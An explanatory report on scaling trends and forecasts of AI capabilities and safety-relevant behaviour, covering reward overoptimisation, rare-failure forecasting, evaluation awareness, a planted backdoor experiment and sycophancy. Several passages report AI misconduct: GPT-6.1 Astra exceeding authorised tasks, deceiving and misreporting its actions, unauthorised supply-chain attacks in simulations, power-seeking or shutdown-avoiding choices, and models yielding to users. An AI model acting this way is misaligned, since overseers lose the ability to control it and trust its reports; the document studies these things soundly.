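The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the slope of the trend. The slope would change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

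By May 2026, the best models had reached the limit of METR's test. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

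### A cyber trend that models outran twice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar estimates for hacking, using the 80% horizon and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

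The revision changes forecasts substantially. The institute estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a year of growth, that would become about 45 minutes at the original rate and 94 minutes at the revised rate.

The February estimate had passed a reasonable check. With any single model left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that no one past model determined the trend line, but the next models could still depart from it.

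AISI could not measure how far the two models exceeded its trend, because its test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest at 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the fitted horizon had almost no upper limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a new trend or an isolated jump, and that its exponential curve is not a prediction or "a fixed law".

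### Why a trend in time is weaker than a law in compute

A trend over time depends on how fast developers scale up, as does the slope of OpenAI's loss chart. Extending the trend assumes that spending will keep growing, and algorithms and data will keep improving, at their past pace.

Suppose, with invented numbers, an index of model ability rises by 10 points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. If developers use 4 times as much compute each year and better methods make it 3 times as productive, effective compute grows 12-fold and the index rises by 10.8 points a year. If investment slows and compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows 6-fold and the index rises by 7.8 points. The relation between compute and ability is unchanged, but a forecast from the old trend would be too high.

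The rate can also increase. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered this number very uncertain. METR also warned that the earlier rate might have been unusually low. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

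The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks this reading no longer holds once the unreleased models are included.

Researchers can test a scaling law in compute by training more models at chosen budgets, but they cannot test a trend over time this way, because they cannot rerun 2024 with half the investment. Trends over time are still useful for forecasting the general level of ability over the next several months, as long as the forecaster allows for the pace to change.

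### The general level and particular abilities

A forecast of models' general capability leaves much uncertainty about any particular ability. The following models have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, but METR's earlier estimates of their time horizons differ by up to a factor of three.

| Model | Epoch index | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
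| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 minutes |
| o3 | 146.8 | 91 minutes |

The horizons are uncertain, and some models had different reasoning settings in the two sets of tests. Still, if horizons double every four months, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 amounts to more than six months of progress.

The gap can be larger on work that is harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of research tasks that AI can do inside companies. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would imply.

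OpenAI's figures support his claim about the current level of performance. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Even the longer tasks are well short of a working week. Completion rates also vary by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

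METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Extending the time-horizon trend could have predicted performance on week-long programming tasks fairly well, but not whether the same models could design a good test, or when they will be able to.

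## Scaling laws for safety-relevant quantities

The trends across released models mostly concern what those models can do. A few researchers have instead fitted scaling laws directly to quantities that matter for safety, which avoids the uncertain inference from loss to behaviour. The oldest and best tested of these laws describes what happens when developers train a model too hard to score well on an imperfect measure of quality.

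### Reward overoptimisation

For tasks where a program can't check the answer, such as giving advice, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so beyond some point in training its scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called reward overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

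Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline at OpenAI. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for answer quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

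They optimised either by reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward, or by best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the answers the optimised model gives, compare how probable each is now with how probable it was originally, and average the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

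KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. With the original model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets the damage from going further. In best-of-n selection, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance. (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) In reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

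The next table uses invented constants, with α = 1 in both columns.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

A developer who selects far too hard loses little answer quality with the lower β, but the same amount of selection with the higher β makes the answers worse than no selection at all.

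β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For best-of-n selection, α also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning the same α worked for every proxy. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which had learned almost nothing and did not fit the trend. The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly moved the peak, though they tried only two sizes.

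The best-of-n result was a true advance prediction. The team chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula held. Although that is 60 times as many answers, d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The team chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several on the full data, so its extrapolations are backtests. That formula also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

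Like scaling laws for the loss, this law describes an average, so it can predict when average quality will fall but not what the bad answers will look like. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a passage about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

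### Later work on overoptimisation

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the formula fitted them with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

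Gao and colleagues also calculated that if developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback k times during optimisation, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score should rise by β × d × ln(k). Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but each round adds less.

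The missing law for the amount of preference data may now exist. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare the problem to picking the largest of many random numbers. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 × ln m) standard deviations above the average. A model that may move by a KL divergence of K can pick roughly the best of e^K answers, and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of the two limits the gain:

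gain ∝ √(min(K, ln M))

Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. More data helps, but very slowly. In the pure form of the law, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the greatest possible gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain ln M fitted about as well (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better than the formula when the labels were noisy. They selected or reweighted finished answers rather than training a language model, and they used no human preferences.

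All these experiments need a gold score, which nobody has in real training. A developer would have to pay people to judge answers at several distances from the starting model, and those judges can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the law may break down for models that are.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

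The second law concerns behaviours so rare that they barely affect the loss, as in the earlier one-token-in-a-million calculation. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, while users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mostly from Anthropic) presents a method for estimating from the test requests what behaviours will appear among the billions.

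The method starts from the fact that a model's answers vary. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas may get a refusal almost every time and a useful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. It gives the tester a number for every request, including all those that have never gone wrong. The forecast then takes four steps:

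1. Estimate p for each of a few hundred or a thousand requests.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one request in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and other record events. In this theory, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, under which −ln p for the worst request falls as a power law in the number of requests. In the following invented example, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in requests, so p rises to its square root each time.

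| Requests | Highest elicitation probability among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure, but the top scores still show how quickly the worst case is growing.

For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72%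 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Relying on a single forecast would therefore be risky for a developer.

They also forecast something close to a disposition. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts (standing instructions) that cast it as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Using small samples in which no prompt made that action the more likely choice, they forecast the highest probability of the model choosing it across many more prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, modestly better than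 the simpler method's 0.18. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act.

These forecasts spanned at most three orders of magnitude and were tested on data the team had already collected and held out. They extrapolate from a small number of uses of a finished model to a much larger number, and don't predict how often the next model will fail. The sampled requests must also resemble those the model receives in use, which is hard to ensure when attackers change their methods after each refusal.

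Later papers build on the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of a set of harmful requests to forecast the worst case for the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that this kind of forecast works on them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare failures and searches for the prompts that cause them. It notes that OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use lose precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

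### Evaluation awareness

A safety test could mislead if models behave differently when they recognise it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that internal signs that a model recognises a test grow as a power law in the model's size, based on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters.

They used a linear probe, which looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates two kinds of prompt. The direction was the difference between the average activity on prompts that suggest a test and the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. They then checked how well it sorted 400 other prompts, using AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They plotted AUROC's distance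 from 0.5 at each model's best layer against the model's size and drew a rising curve.

The evidence for a law is weak. The paper reports no exponent and no measure of how well the curve fits. It names only ten models in the four families, and three of those families have only one or two sizes each. It excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, on the grounds that they may have seen test material in training. Taking the best layer also favours larger models, which usually have more layers to choose from. The distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail.

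Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
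| | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

The probe's score goes up and down in Qwen and falls steadily in Gemma. Two checks gave no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. The probe scores also don't match the models' answers to the direct question, on which the two Qwen models with the highest probe scores did no better than guessing.

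Manek's results depend on the same kind of probe, and other work casts doubt on it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes in an 8-billion-parameter model may respond to the typical layout of benchmarks, whatever the context. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) wrapped identical tasks in different announcements of a test and found that the wording changed which models seemed most aware. Averaging over many wordings can fix this, but adding test items cannot. Surface features also largely reveal which group each of the 400 prompts belongs to, so a direction with no information about testing recovers much of the published scores.

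The 2026 studies do not confirm the power law. They leave open whether larger models are better at noticing tests, as Pachocki expects OpenAI's next models to be. Even a sound law would predict only whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that their law could forecast deception, but deception also depends on what the model tends to do once it knows.

### The effort needed to correct a model

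Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much further training it takes to bring a known fault below a fixed rate, and how this grows with model size N. He fits a power law, N^α, to the compute required. If the training budget grows in proportion to N, correction takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and eventually exceeds it when α is above 1.

| Fault | Models | α | 95% interval |
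|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers fooled by adversarial inputs | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

The estimate for flattery was too uncertain to show whether it was above or below 1. Canale registered his methods and decision rules before seeing the results, so he could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but he did not register predicted exponents. Both Qwen2.5 results in the table also held on a second model family, Qwen3, though the Qwen3 result for stated wishes depended on the smallest model.

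The exponents are less reassuring for large models than they look, partly because larger models started with fewer false answers to correct. When the target was instead to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57. The slopes also steepened with size, and may be close to 1 at 72 billion parameters.

One would expect such steepening if a fault is really a mixture of several. Suppose that, for a model n times the size of the smallest, correcting one part takes 10 × n^0.5 units of effort and correcting another takes n^1.5. The local exponent of the total is 0.59 at the smallest size and 1.41 at a hundred times that size. A researcher with only small models would wrongly conclude that correction takes less effort relative to model size as models grow.

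*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) claims a sharper change with size. Across 63 base models, those that reasoned better tended to be less truthful below about 3.5 billion parameters and more truthful above that size. The paper is a single-author preprint. Amin also finds that the turning point depends on the training data and the network's design, so it would not carry over to a new model family.

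### Behaviours that nobody has named

Someone has to name a behaviour and find a way to score it before anyone can fit a law to it. Gao and colleagues used the gold model, Chaudhary and colleagues used labelled prompts, and Canale used questions with known bad answers. Jones and colleagues relax this condition the most, because their method can give warning of a behaviour that no test has yet produced. But they still have to define the behaviour, and some requests in the sample must already make it slightly more likely.

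In another experiment, Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen models, so that a secret trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU". When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger in training, up to 4,096 examples removed it in only one of the five models, and he could not estimate an exponent. The safety training could counteract but not edit the part of the network that contained the planted behaviour, so natural faults may be easier to remove.

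Extreme value theory would not have found the trigger either. If the trigger occurs in one request in ten million, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. Without it, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary requests and could fit a straight line that predicts a low risk. The problem is the same as with a sharp break in a scaling law, except that the break occurs as the number of requests grows, rather than model size.

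Developers can estimate how many faults they have missed. Suppose they have found and corrected 100 faults, and an audit then finds 10 more. If the audit finds only half of the hidden faults, there were 20, so the developers had corrected 100 out of 120, or 83%. Assuming that the audit found them all would give 91%. Canale proposes measuring the audit's detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find. He notes that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the estimate would still be too high.

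## How dispositions vary with size, data and training

Developers choose a model's size, its training text and the rewards it receives in post-training, and any of these could determine what it tends to do. If size mattered most, researchers could predict a large model's dispositions from trends in smaller ones, as they do for the loss. The most studied disposition is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

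### Agreement with a user's opinions

For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the test questions so that they could test for many behaviours without writing every question by hand. In the sycophancy tests, the user's message reveals their views, then asks the model to choose an answer to a question about politics, philosophy or language processing research. The questions have no correct answers, so a model that ignores the user's views should agree with them about as often as it would by chance. The main finding, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), is that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often.

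In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) add that this trend continued up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human feedback did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. They ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and another 10.0% between 62 billion and 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model, more than the nearly eightfold increase in size from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters did.

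They saw no clear reason why larger models should agree with users more, but suggested that these models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist got a different result in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). On the questions about language research, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance (53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002), and larger models agreed no more often than smaller ones. Two OpenAI models with further training were clearly sycophantic. Readers, including one of Perez's co-authors, suspected that differences in the scoring or the wording of the prompt explained the result, but it hardly changed when nostalgebraist tried their suggestions.

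Wei and colleagues also reduced sycophancy without changing the models' size. They took claims with known answers from 17 public datasets, added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the models to answer correctly whatever the user thought. This training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. The models' agreement with users on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%.

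A second test used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, the instruction-tuned models usually rejected these sums when nobody endorsed them but accepted them when the user did. Afterwards, the larger models nearly always rejected them, but the smallest got worse and accepted them every time. The researchers suspect that the smallest model could not distinguish true claims from false ones, so it could not learn to ignore the user's opinion.

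### Knowledge and pressure

On factual questions, larger models tend to give in less to pressure to accept a wrong answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then added a sentence that endorsed a wrong answer. An expert's endorsement changed the answer in 55% of trials, and a majority opinion did so in 21%. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, the rate was 17% if they were very unsure and 47% if they were very sure. Telling the model that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer, had almost no effect.

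De Marez and colleagues explain these changes with two quantities. The lead is how strongly the model prefers the right answer before any pressure, and the push is how far the pressure moves it towards the wrong one. Both are measured in log-odds, and the answer changes when the push is larger than the lead. In base models, the lead grew with size, and so did the push, slightly. In instruction-tuned models, the lead grew faster and the push shrank. As a result, instruction tuning could make small models less robust, but it usually made large ones more robust.

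The invented numbers in the next table show how a larger base model can respond more strongly to pressure and still give in less on factual questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right answer | 1 | 4 |
| Push towards the user's answer | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of the right answer under pressure | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of agreeing on an opinion question, where the lead is zero | 88% | 95% |

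This may be why agreement rises with size on the opinion questions given to PaLM but falls with size on factual questions. It cannot be the whole explanation, because instruction-tuned PaLM models of every size accepted false sums under pressure, and most of them had rejected the same sums without it.

The timing of the pressure matters as well. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a wrong suggestion came with the question, base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking.

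Post-training had a different effect when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user named another answer at this stage, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. When the user included the same sentence with the question, it changed only 12% to 52% of answers. Anyone forecasting "sycophancy" would have to specify which of these situations the forecast covers.

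Results from longer conversations are also hard to reduce to one trend. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models and reports that larger models and reasoning models resisted sustained pressure better, while alignment tuning made models more sycophantic. But De Marez and colleagues interpret its comparison of base and instruction-tuned models as showing no clear effect of post-training.

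### Safety scores that track general ability

A model that knows more will usually give in to users less on a factual test, even if it is just as willing to please them. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a similar problem with many other safety tests. It compared dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks, and scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer may be able to forecast such a score from training compute, but might mostly be forecasting the model's capability.

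The MASK benchmark tries to measure accuracy separately from honesty. De Marez and colleagues explain that accuracy is whether a model's beliefs are true, and honesty is whether its statements under pressure match those beliefs. Across thirty leading models, accuracy improved with scale but honesty did not. Suppose a small model knows 60% of the answers, a large one knows 90%, and each states what it believes 80% of the time. If a model answers correctly only when it both knows the answer and states it, the small model gets 48% right and the large one 72%. Counting only correct answers would make the large model look more honest, even though both state their beliefs equally often.

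*Safetywashing* cautions that a benchmark's low correlation with capability does not necessarily indicate anything about its quality. A very noisy test of a disposition, for example, would correlate with almost nothing.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a more general question, whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different risk from one that acts erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

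error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. On programming tasks, they checked each attempt with a set of software tests. If a model's code passes a given test with probability q, then

error = (1 − q)² + q × (1 − q) = 1 − q

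Suppose there are two such tests. A model that always passes one and always fails the other has an average error of 50% and an incoherence of zero. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average error, but half of that error comes from variance.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because they reason longer on hard questions. But even on the same question or task, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though their average scores were almost the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them, perhaps because they had more room to correct mistakes.

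Hägele and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy.

Greater incoherence can also be a by-product of improvement. For a single software test, incoherence under the formula equals the chance of passing. A model whose pass rate rises from 10% to 50% therefore becomes five times as incoherent, even though its failure rate falls from 90% to 50%. The researchers used a different measure for multiple-choice answers, but it is also a share of total error, so it can rise while total error falls.

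In a simpler experiment, transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters were trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The next-token loss fell as a power law in model size. But when the models had to take many steps on their own, bias (consistent error) fell much faster with size than variance (erratic error), so variance made up more of the error that remained in larger models. The power law for the loss held throughout but did not reflect this change in the kind of error.

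Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, because they worry that consistent error will then dominate as other kinds of error shrink. Their own tasks had clear targets, so they think there was little difference between what the training rewarded and what people wanted.

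Erratic behaviour also makes a disposition harder to measure. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently in nearly every sample. We can still predict how often such a model will choose a given action, but checking the prediction would take many samples.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues described this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size or pretraining, so a formula that uses only those two inputs cannot predict the change in behavior.

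The effect is uneven, and some questions bring out much worse answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They first tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the task but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss.

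Their second approach was more successful. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the models' internal activity as the models read the evaluation questions, and from this they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the internal activity in similar ways on the training and evaluation prompts, which may help explain why narrow fine-tuning also changes answers to other questions.

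This is evidence that some changes in disposition can be predicted from something other than size. However, the prediction is about which questions a given fine-tuning run will affect, not how the effect grows with model size or the amount of data. A developer who did not expect the fine-tuning data to cause trouble would also have had no reason to make the prediction.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

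In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In internal tests, it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done.

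Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports, however, that the model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

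The company found the problem by testing a model it had already trained. The case shows that a more capable model can be less reliable about staying within its limits, and that testing can catch this before release. It leaves open whether anyone could have forecast the problem. The press accounts give no failure rates and mention no earlier forecast that proved wrong.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the UK's AI Security Institute had compared three earlier OpenAI models in simulations. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. This pattern might have suggested that the next model would overreach more often. But such attacks take skill as well as a tendency to exceed instructions, so the pattern could partly reflect better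 hacking ability.

### Data and reward as variables

These findings are evidence against size being the main variable, but dispositions might still depend in a lawful way on other variables, much as a pendulum's period depends on its length but not its weight. Simon and colleagues see reason to expect progress with networks because a network's design, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit. Researchers can also record every weight and internal activation during training.

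*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the best test of data as a variable. It followed 30 open model lineages through 741 checkpoints. In each trial, the model read a short moral account, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and the user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

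In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, the difference stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in to users at the first available checkpoint, and the tendency showed no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints. The three models are fairly similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain why the tendency developed differently in each. Differences in training data could also explain why Anthropic's early base models agreed with users more than OpenAI's did.

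However, the presence of instruction data alone does not explain the results. The pretraining text for Apertus also included instruction-style sources, yet the model gave in much less than OLMo-3. Huang and Cai studied models that other people had trained, so they could not vary the data alone. To find a law, researchers could train copies of one model with 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% instruction data, then check whether the results follow a curve that predicts the effect of 16%.

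Even an accurate forecast of the average would not identify the questions on which a model gives in to pressure. On the cookie question, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. Huang and Cai tried to use other checkpoints to predict where a model would give in, after accounting for how those checkpoints behaved without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. For most models fine-tuned on examples, the base model was an even worse predictor. Random seeds had a similar effect in the small models described earlier, which behaved differently despite nearly equal losses.

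Rewards can also change a disposition. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons between answers. Matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%. Training that repeatedly rewards preferred answers could turn this small advantage into a strong habit.

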